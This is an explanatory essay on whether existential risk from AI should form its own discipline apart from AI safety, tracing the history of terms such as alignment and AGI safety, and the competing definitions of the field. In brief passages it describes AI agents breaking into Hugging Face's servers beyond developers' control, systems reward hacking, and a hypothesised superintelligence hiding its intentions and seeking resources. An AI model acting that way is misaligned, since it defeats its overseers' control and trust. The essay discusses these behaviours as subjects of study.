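# Should existential risk from AI be a separate discipline from AI safety?

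## What AI safety, AI ethics and existential risk mean, and what makes a discipline

AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of its researchers work on flaws in systems that people use today. Others work on existential risk from AI, the possibility that systems far more capable than people will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Some researchers want a separate field for existential risk, while others think a split would weaken both kinds of work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a detailed philosophical case against a separate field, whatever it is called.

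How these terms are defined has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundary affects what its members have to read, who works with whom, which standards reviewers apply and whom outsiders treat as experts. It also affects who gets money and jobs. For example, a foundation with a programme for "AI safety" has to decide whether a study of biased hiring software qualifies, and if it doesn't, the foundation will never assess the study's quality.

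Governments face the same decision when they seek advice. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists effects on jobs, human autonomy and the environment among the report's subjects, alongside malfunctions and malicious use. If the sponsors had taken "AI safety" to mean the study of human extinction, a labour-market specialist would have had little reason to take part.

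### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of control over its future. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow would qualify even if nobody died.

Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk and covers any very large-scale harm, including harm from which humanity could recover. If terrorists used an AI system to help design a pathogen that killed several million people, that would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one.

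Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. A standard example is face-analysis software that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a hypothetical or emerging system that is about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system could draft a contract, plan a chemistry project and manage a budget about as well as the people who do those jobs. Superintelligence is the usual word for a system that far surpasses people.

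Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers or users intend. A system is misaligned if, for instance, it has learned to flatter users who want accurate answers. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes a broader definition from Richard Ngo and colleagues, which requires a system's goals to match "human values or interests". A system that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned under the first definition but misaligned under the second.

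Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control" where researchers might say "existential risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse need not be permanent, so some losses of control would not be existential. The report also notes that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are and how bad they would be.

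None of this gives a clean division of labour. "Present" refers to time and "existential" to severity, so many harms don't fit neatly into either category. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a present harm and nowhere near a catastrophe, but it was also a small case of AI systems acting outside their developers' control, which is what worries people who study existential risk.

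Writers have often called the two sides "near-term" and "long-term" instead. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop both terms because he finds "long-term" confusing given newer forecasts. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tended to put the decisive breakthrough decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years.

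"AI ethics" refers to the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. The meaning of "AI safety" is more disputed. The broadest definition covers all harm from AI, and so includes much of AI ethics. Häggström uses a narrow definition, under which AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

### What counts as a discipline

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "discipline" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers studying one subject, and treat "field" as a synonym. AI safety is plainly a discipline in that sense. They acknowledge that some readers reserve the word for communities with a high level of institutional recognition, such as university departments of their own. Journals and degrees also count as this kind of recognition. A few hundred people who go to the same workshops and argue on the same web forum would be a discipline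 only in the looser sense.

A separate discipline in the loose sense can form without anybody founding it, because people stop working together. Something like this may have happened between safety and ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that over 80% of collaborations in a sample of conference papers stayed inside one community or the other. The study did not measure the distance between existential-risk research and the rest of AI safety. A discipline in the strict sense needs posts, editors and students, so somebody has to decide to pay for it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a boundary to have stronger effects the more firmly journals, funders and departments build it into their routines.

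The loose sense suits this debate better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini end their paper with recommendations about publication venues, teams inside AI companies and funders' policies, none of which depend on whether any university has a department of AI safety.

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for the efforts by which researchers settle who and what belongs to their field. The term comes from Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had long searched for the property that distinguishes science from everything else, and Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Gieryn observed that people draw the line every day without having settled that question, as when schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, or journal editors reject papers as unscientific. In his account, people do boundary work by attributing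 selected characteristics to science in order to mark some other activity as non-science. Boundary work brings rewards because authority, careers and money go to those inside the boundary.

One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the Church, but as abstract and pure when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines many Britons thought owed little to university research. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science has both characteristics and Tyndall chose the one that separated it from the rival he was arguing against.

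Another case is the campaign by Edinburgh's anatomists against phrenologists, who claimed to read people's faculties from the bumps on their heads. The phrenologists lost a university chair, the use of lecture halls and nearly all access to the Royal Society of Edinburgh. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but still excluded the phrenologists. A field can adopt a group's ideas without admitting its members, so shared methods don't prove that two research communities are one.

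Gieryn describes three occasions for boundary work: when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or "pseudo", or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. He thought the same style was used to separate disciplines and specialties within science. For AI, the concept helps explain why people fight so hard over two words. It cannot show where the boundary should be, because a researcher may benefit from a boundary and still be right about it.

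### Two communities

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI safety and AI ethics both formed in the mid-2010s but have older roots.

AI safety has its roots in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about superintelligence as a threat to human existence, Yudkowsky in a 2008 essay and Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström outlines the argument. It assumes that people can fairly soon build a machine vastly better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power over the world. Two further claims explain why such a machine could be dangerous. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that nearly any final goal gives a sufficiently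 intelligent machine reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Together, these claims imply that people need to solve alignment before they build such a machine. Häggström admits that this is not a theorem, but he thinks it has stood up to more than a decade of criticism.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned the worry into a programme for machine-learning researchers. It has five parts:

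- avoiding harmful side effects of a system's work;
- preventing "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot check in full ("scalable oversight");
- letting a system explore without dangerous mistakes;
- keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

Roytburg and Miller trace several of these problems back to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios. But Amodei and colleagues described their subject as harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of "real-world AI systems", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite that description in support of a broad definition of the field. Both readings are fair, so the paper that did most to set the technical agenda does not establish whether AI safety was ever only about existential risk.

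Early AI safety had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that gave existential risk high moral priority. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in a 2024 ethnography. According to Bo and colleagues' summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed's team described close-knit networks that shared a jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had more influence on policy than the group's size would suggest. Bo and colleagues add that AI safety has since widened, partly in response to such criticism, to include governance and the larger systems in which people use AI.

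AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms, and it grew faster once deployed systems began to cause visible harm. Algorithmic discrimination was a central subject. The field's two best-known conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. At the first FAccT, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented their study of unequal accuracy in commercial software that classifies faces by gender.

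The two communities also came to explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social system that has passed its old inequities on to a machine. Ethics researchers therefore ask whose values an "aligned" system serves, and often look for the remedy in regulation or in giving affected people a part in the design. These are tendencies, and many papers would be hard to assign to either community.

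### The quarrel of 2023

The AI ethics and AI safety communities were on bad terms before the public heard about it. Häggström recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing expert then on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

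Two open letters brought the dispute into the newspapers in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories of one called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published the other, a single sentence, on 30 May. Hundreds of people signed this statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

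Those last signatories did much to shape the reaction. Gebru objected to warnings about AI agency from people who had invested billions in the companies building it, and some commentators suspected a public-relations exercise or an attempt to influence regulation. *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, called existential risk from AI a ghost story. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had said when the statement came out that bias and misinformation were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

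Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both AI ethics and AI safety. The finding needs some caution because he says openly that his sympathies lie with safety, and part of his evidence is what safety researchers tell him in conversation. Safety researchers may also complain less about who gets the headlines simply because they are the ones getting them.

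Talk of extinction could take attention from present harms, or it could raise interest in AI's effects generally and benefit work on both. This is an empirical question. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023 and says that neither is conclusive. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose over the rest of that year, though many other things were happening at the time. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. These findings make it hard to claim confidently that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. But both studies concern publicity, and a permanent boundary between research fields might have quite different effects.

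### Three proposals

People who want existential risk to be "separate" may have any of three changes in mind.

The reserved-name proposal would use the term "AI safety" only for work on existential risk. It would not require a new institution. Researchers who study bias or privacy would continue their work but would have no claim to the label or to the grants and committee seats that come with it.

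Under the new-discipline proposal, the term "AI safety" could stay as broad as anyone likes. People who study existential risk would leave to set up a field under another name, with its own conferences and funding and perhaps, in time, its own degrees.

Under the subfield proposal, existential risk would stay within a broad AI safety field as a specialty, as cardiology is within medicine. It would have its own experts and workshops but share journals and funders with the rest of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is organized this way. Its table of contents lists loss-of-control assessment as one of five headings under risk assessment, alongside system evaluations and the analysis of downstream impact.

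An argument for a reserved name, a subfield or a new discipline is often no argument for the other two. If extinction would be uniquely bad, that is a reason to have specialists in it, but they could work in a subfield as well as in a new discipline. Public confusion over the word "safety" is a reason to rename a field, but it has no bearing on which researchers should share a conference. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose both the reserved name and the new discipline. Their definition of AI safety leaves room for a subfield, but they also want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and it is unclear how much of a specialty's usual independence the subfield would then keep.

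## What the names AGI safety, AI safety and ML safety are used to include and exclude

People who study existential risk from AI have repeatedly renamed their subject. Since 2001 they have called it Friendly AI, AI safety, AI alignment, AGI safety, AI existential safety and, half-jokingly, AI notkilleveryoneism. They usually changed names because other people had begun to use the old one more broadly, a problem that anyone who wants to reserve "AI safety" for existential risk has to address.

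### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

In 2001 Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for the study of how to make advanced AI systems act in ways that benefit people and don't harm them. He meant systems that could make plans in the real world, so the name excluded the software of the day. The name covered any technique that would produce good behaviour, including isolating a system from the outside world or limiting its abilities, but "friendly" sounded like a narrower project of giving machines kind intentions.

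By 2014 academics were taking an interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, both wanted a more neutral name. Neither liked "the control problem", the term in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. MIRI staff recall that Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation and that both then started using it in public.

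Russell and MIRI later discovered that they meant different things by "alignment". Russell meant giving AI systems good goals that defer to people. MIRI meant getting good results from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, which is also what it had meant by "Friendly AI". MIRI's usage also shifted. In its research agenda of December 2014, MIRI called a system aligned if the system reliably pursued beneficial goals. In its agenda of July 2016, it meant aligned with the interests of the system's operators. People who were there still disagree about which sense came first.

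Disagreement over what "alignment" means affects what counts as alignment research. If it means whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, almost anyone who thinks their work is useful can claim to do it, including AI ethics researchers and engineers who make systems more capable. A narrower definition, that a system tries to do what its operators want, excludes work on misuse by those operators, all law and diplomacy, and any method of containing a system with bad goals.

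For a while "alignment" was the narrow alternative to "AI safety". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a question on the web forum LessWrong, says that "AI safety" had come to cover ethical and security concerns about AI in general, and people wanted a word for existential risk specifically. The questioner had seen this preference only among existential-risk researchers from the forum's own circle. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI objected instead that "safety" names one part of the problem as if it were the whole, and that people take it to mean that a harmless but useless AGI would be a success. He added that "alignment" was also "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need another word.

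AI companies now also use "alignment" for routine work on making chatbots more helpful. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute, describes a recent conversation with a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

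### "AI safety" and the attempts to narrow it

According to the same essay, researchers adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on existential risk more respectable, by broadening the subject to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the term has been restricted to catastrophic harm since it was first used. Their evidence is a statement by MIRI that early research should go into aligning future systems.

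Both accounts can be true. The people who cared most about existential risk chose a name with a wider ordinary meaning, which let others join without sharing their motive. The history is therefore a poor guide to how the name should be used today, because advocates of a narrow definition can cite the founders' purpose and advocates of a broad one can cite the words the founders chose.

Newcomers took the broad wording literally. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines AI safety as machine-learning research into the causes of unintended behaviour and into tools that make systems work safely and reliably. This definition covers delivery robots as well as superintelligence, but it excludes deliberate misuse and most work on regulation. Yarin Gal, who was a research director at the UK institute alongside the person who wrote *“Alignment”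 and “Safety”, part one*, applied the label "AI safety" to himself but not the narrower "AI existential safety".

People popularised the term "AI existential safety" to resist this dilution of "AI safety". ARCHES, a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, used it for one extreme part of AI safety. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the history of the subject, defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. That definition excludes a biased lending program and a fatal crash caused by a car's software.

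"Existential safety" covers fewer harms than "AI safety" but more remedies than "alignment". A treaty against building certain systems, or better methods of checking a system before release, would contribute to existential safety without aligning anything. Better alignment also doesn't always reduce existential risk. A modest improvement might mainly increase demand for AI, and perfectly obedient systems could still cause disaster if enough reckless people gave them orders. Someone who uses "existential safety" and "alignment" interchangeably therefore assumes that alignment is the way to prevent an existential catastrophe, which needs to be argued for.

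A reply to *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who was content to use "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better term. He thought it was the most popular of the relatively unambiguous names. Outsiders may still take "existential" to mean "extinction".

Yudkowsky then promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name too blunt for any company to want to use for a product feature. MIRI (2023) published a post about a neglected "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The joking name makes the stakes plain, but taken literally it excludes every existential catastrophe with survivors, which is probably more than its users want to exclude. It also suggests that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which some people who take existential risk seriously doubt. It never became the usual name, and it seems unlikely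 that a university department would adopt it.

### ML safety

"ML" stands for machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, sets out an agenda for ML safety, which it defines as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

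Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the definition as an example of researchers treating AI safety as mainly about catastrophe, and they gloss "long-tail risks" as roughly "catastrophic risks". That gloss is too narrow, because the tail of a distribution contains all its rare and extreme cases, and many of these are too small to count as catastrophes. An overturned lorry at night is a tail event for a self-driving car, and the crash might kill one family. The agenda of Hendrycks and his colleagues includes making systems withstand rare events and attacks, which is useful for cars and trading software whether or not anyone builds AGI. The definition also places only an "emphasis" on long-tail risks, which leaves room for other work.

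Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a better case with "long-term", which does push discrimination by today's hiring software towards the edge of the field. But the firmest limit on what counts as ML safety is method. A legal scholar who designs a licensing system for advanced AI may do more to prevent extinction than an engineer who makes image classifiers more robust, yet only the engineer is doing machine-learning research. As a name for a discipline of existential risk, "ML safety" would therefore cover work that has little to do with the subject and exclude much of the relevant work.

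### Does "AGI safety" name a second discipline?

"AGI safety" is the name that bears most directly on whether a separate discipline already exists. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) sets out the case that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. Ngo has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the subject, has recommended his report as an introduction. It opens with the concern that motivates "technical AGI safety research", which is that people might build autonomous agents far more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with their own, and humanity would become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

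Harding and Kirk-Giannini read Ngo's "AGI safety" as another name for the discipline that others call "AI safety". They think he uses it to signal that fear of future catastrophe motivates the whole discipline, and they deny that he meant to distinguish two disciplines, or even a discipline and its subfield.

The discussion beneath Ngo's report makes this reading hard to defend. A reader complained that "AI safety" was a misleading name for Ngo's subject because it also covers things like preventing car crashes, and suggested "AI existential safety" or "AI alignment" instead. Ngo found the point reasonable but disliked both alternatives and proposed "AGI safety". The reader agreed that this was more specific but thought it still didn't show the scale of the problem, since the report was about extinction and AGI could presumably also cause medium-sized accidents. Ngo conceded this but asked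 who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI, and another reader replied that he had talked about them. Ngo also thought that putting "extinction" in the title would use up "weirdness points".

Ngo therefore accepted that "AI safety" might reasonably mean something wider, and chose "AGI safety" to describe his own subject more precisely. That is close to the subfield reading that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. They are right, however, that he attached a claim to the label. He wanted to suggest that the stakes with AGI would be so high that people should take "safety" to mean existential safety by default. He was choosing a title for a report, not proposing a new discipline, and nobody in the exchange discussed separate journals, funders or conferences.

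Sam Bowman's 2022 guide for technical researchers who are new to the area gives Harding and Kirk-Giannini stronger support. Bowman puts five labels in one heading: AI safety, AI alignment, AGI safety, AI existential safety and AI x-risk ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He treats them all as names for the same research project, which is making sure that AI progress doesn't end civilisation. He lists AI ethics separately, as a neighbouring community, and estimates that only a small minority of its questions overlap with those of AI safety.

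However, Bowman writes that "AI safety" is the most common name but is "extremely vague", and that many projects and funders that use it have little to do with the risks he describes. His guide maps the communities a newcomer would run into, and he warns that it reflects his own acquaintances and will soon be out of date. It is good evidence of how one research community talked in 2022, but weaker evidence that people in that community thought nobody else was entitled to the name.

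Later uses of "AGI safety" differ in scope. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, which would include some recoverable catastrophes. It names four sources of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural problems that arise when many people and systems interact. Its technical proposals address misuse and misalignment. At least one alignment researcher excludes misuse from the term. On his usage, a murderer deliberately using an AGI to kill everyone would not be a failure of AGI safety, just as "nuclear weapons safety" covers accidental detonations but not authorised launches.

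Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their case applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, so their conclusion can hold despite a mistake about Ngo. But the mistake weakens their description of the field, because they cite his wording as evidence that researchers push bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins of AI safety. A researcher who says "AGI safety" to be specific may just be leaving the broader term "AI safety" to others. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* is a clearer example of existential risk presented as its own field. It describes AI existential safety as a young field that has matured from speculation into "a rigorous, academic discipline".

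### Governments rename their institutes

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on freedom of speech, and would have a new criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office.

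The announcement covers harms of different severity, from AI-designed pathogens, which could be catastrophic, to fraud, which already does serious harm to individuals. The government was therefore not reserving the institute for existential risk. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said that the institute's work would not change. The institute's launch of a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025 partly supports his claim, since few people would associate that subject with the word "security".

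The American institute changed more of its stated purpose. In a 2024 document that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, the US AI Safety Institute said its task was to help advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made the centre industry's main government contact for testing AI systems, and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

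Taken literally, "demonstrable" would rule out much of the case for existential risk, which depends on systems that nobody has yet built. It would not rule out discrimination, which researchers have demonstrated many times, but discrimination isn't among the priorities either. So the change of scope favoured risks that national-security policy already covers, rather than the concerns of either community.

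*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* attributes some of the rebranding of "AI safety" as "AI security" to politics. It says the Trump administration and technology companies tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", a link made easier by work on racial and gender bias in early language models. This made it easier to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. This is one insider's interpretation, and the British government had its own reasons for the rebranding. If the interpretation is even partly right, it is evidence that when different kinds of research share a name, political attacks on one can harm another.

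### Safety against security

While governments were swapping the words "safety" and "security", Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) tried to give each a fixed meaning in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They distinguish the two by intent, defining AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

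They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. This catches random errors but not changes made by an enemy, who can calculate a new checksum for the altered message. An accident and an attack may do the same damage to the message, but detecting the attack requires a code that depends on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver.

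This division doesn't separate present harms from existential risk. Lin and colleagues put both biased medical software and superhuman systems with misaligned goals under safety. Attacks range just as widely, from stealing a company's training data to hijacking a vehicle. However, Lin and colleagues suggest that fear of existential risk helped give "AI safety" its very broad scope in international debate, as in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use as a safety problem.

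Intent is also harder to apply to AI than to a noisy line. If a terrorist downloads a model without safeguards and asks it for help with a pathogen, the harm is intentional, but the terrorist hasn't attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security overlap, though their definition of security fits this case badly. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a security breach, while OpenAI had a safety failure, since no person intended the break-in. Studying such a case takes people from both safety and security.

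These definitions also don't match British usage. The AI Security Institute funds alignment research, which Lin and colleagues class as safety. "Security" in the institute's name means something closer to national security, so an official and a computer scientist could agree to "prioritise AI security" with quite different work in mind.

### What a label can settle

People use a label to judge what to expect and whether they are the intended audience. A student who sees "AI existential safety" on a fellowship advertisement knows that a project on credit scoring has little chance, but would have to ask if the advertisement said "AI safety". Labels also affect who is willing to take part, as Ngo recognised when he kept "extinction" out of his title. A funder can get these benefits now by writing a more precise call for proposals.

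Keeping a label narrow is hard because nobody controls how it is used. "Alignment" and "AI safety" both spread because they became respectable enough for others to want to use them. If existential-risk researchers reclaimed "AI safety" for themselves, its meaning would probably broaden again unless journals and funders policed its use. Awkward names have kept their narrow meanings best, but they also attract the fewest outsiders.

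Reward hacking occurs in ordinary software agents today, and researchers fear that a superintelligence might do something similar with far worse results. Calling both cases "AI safety", or calling one "ML safety" and the other "AGI safety", doesn't show whether the problems differ or whether a remedy for the first would work on the second. To find out, researchers have to look at the causes of each failure and try the remedies on more capable systems.

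## Three definitions of AI safety, tested on cases

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety and call each one a "conception". Philosophers use "concept" for a general idea that people broadly share, and "conception" for a detailed version of it. Almost everybody values justice, for example, but people can disagree about how much equality it requires. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) applies the distinction to AI safety and suggests that critics can object to one conception, such as one tied to a grand view of AGI's place in human history, and still help to develop a better one.

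### The three conceptions

On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm, its timing and the researchers' methods don't affect whether it qualifies. Harm from development includes harm that occurs before anyone uses the finished system, such as harm from the energy used to train it or from the treatment of the workers who process its data.

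The Catastrophic Conception restricts AI safety, exclusively or primarily, to catastrophic harms from future systems. It sets conditions on both severity and time, so a catastrophe caused by a system already in use would meet only the first. A study of biased hiring software would fall outside a field exclusively about catastrophe but could be included in one primarily about catastrophe, where it would probably have low priority.

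Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and recommend changes that reduce the overall risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a strong version, on which work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. They reason that if sharing safety engineers' goals were enough, the definition would be no different from the Safety Conception.

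### What researchers say and what they do

The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes a group's manifest concept, the one people think they are applying, from its operative concept, the one that determines how they apply the word in particular cases. A film festival might announce that it welcomes short films of every kind while its selectors turn down all animation. The festival's manifest concept of a short film includes animation, but its operative concept doesn't.

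Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept of AI safety, but that the operative concept is often narrower. They cite the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which first defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then calls it "particularly concerned with existential risks". They also cite a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to human survival or a risk of permanent disempowerment.

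Other writers make the same shift. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, says the field aims to stop increasingly capable AI from harming people, then in the next sentence describes the danger as AI that will "disempower, destroy or otherwise seriously harm us". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls people concerned with existential threats "the AI-Safety community" for convenience, but warns that the borders are fluid. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, "AI safety" has become shorthand for AI existential safety even though it also covers a larger set of concerns.

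Kirk-Giannini's own work is a mild example. In *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field broadly, as mitigating the harms AI systems cause. But the first research directions they list are building ethical values into AI, supervising systems more capable than people, interpretability, and corrigibility (roughly, designing systems that accept human correction). They say they chose directions where philosophers can contribute most, which may partly explain the list, though philosophers have also written a lot about algorithmic fairness.

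Most of this evidence is definitions and summaries. These are only indirect evidence of the operative concept, which is the one people use to decide particular cases, such as which papers a conference accepts. So the quotations mainly show that researchers describe their field inconsistently.

Company policies are better evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) discusses the frameworks in which developers of advanced AI say what would make them add safeguards. These frameworks converge on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

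Safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, show a similar pattern. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a definition that involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". It notes that some definitions leave out lesser harms from misalignment, such as a chatbot's flattery reinforcing a user's prejudices. In these documents, safety does seem to mean avoiding catastrophe.

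Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety papers. Only 11% of these mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, which fits the claim that researchers treat social harms as marginal. But only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about AI control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and alignment training accounted for 72% of the safety papers.

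Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety and put most research on social bias under ethics, which partly explains their low figure for social harm. The 1.3% figure also understates how much work is motivated by fear of catastrophe, because an interpretability paper written out of fear of extinction still counts as interpretability. Still, these papers mainly study techniques that could apply to harms of any size.

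*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, collected up to November 2023, and found something similar. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a routine source of error in machine learning. The search required some form of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", so it could have missed a hiring study that mentioned only fairness, and it did not cover the web forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place. In practice, people therefore seem to use several concepts of AI safety. Company frameworks come closest to the Catastrophic Conception, and much of the peer-reviewed research comes closer to the Engineering Conception.

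### Six cases

The table applies the three definitions to six kinds of research. The entries follow Harding and Kirk-Giannini on the cases they discuss, and the wording of the definitions on the rest.

| Research | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring software | Yes | No, or only at the margin | Only if it uses methods such as hazard analysis |
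| Adversarial robustness of image classifiers | Yes, if it aims to prevent harm | Only if it aims to prevent future catastrophe | Yes |
| Interpretability of language models | Yes, if it aims to prevent harm | Only if it aims to prevent future catastrophe | Probably, if it helps to predict failures |
| A philosophical argument that agents tend to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| A proposal to license AI models according to training compute | Yes | Yes, if it targets catastrophic harm | No, though some safety engineers might disagree |
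| A right to an explanation of automated decisions | Only if it aims to reduce harm | No | Usually no |

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone alters its input to fool it. For instance, stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier misread it. Most people would call research on this problem safety research, but under the Catastrophic Conception it counts only if the researchers connect it to some future disaster. The same condition applies to research on the inner workings of language models. Two teams could therefore run identical experiments, and only the one that linked its work to a risk such as superintelligence would be doing AI safety under this definition.

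The Engineering Conception sorts the cases differently. It excludes the argument that agents tend to seek power, which is central to the case for existential risk, because that argument is about agents in general rather than an engineered system. It can include the hiring study, because an engineer could list the ways the software might wrongly reject people, estimate how often each happens and recommend controls.

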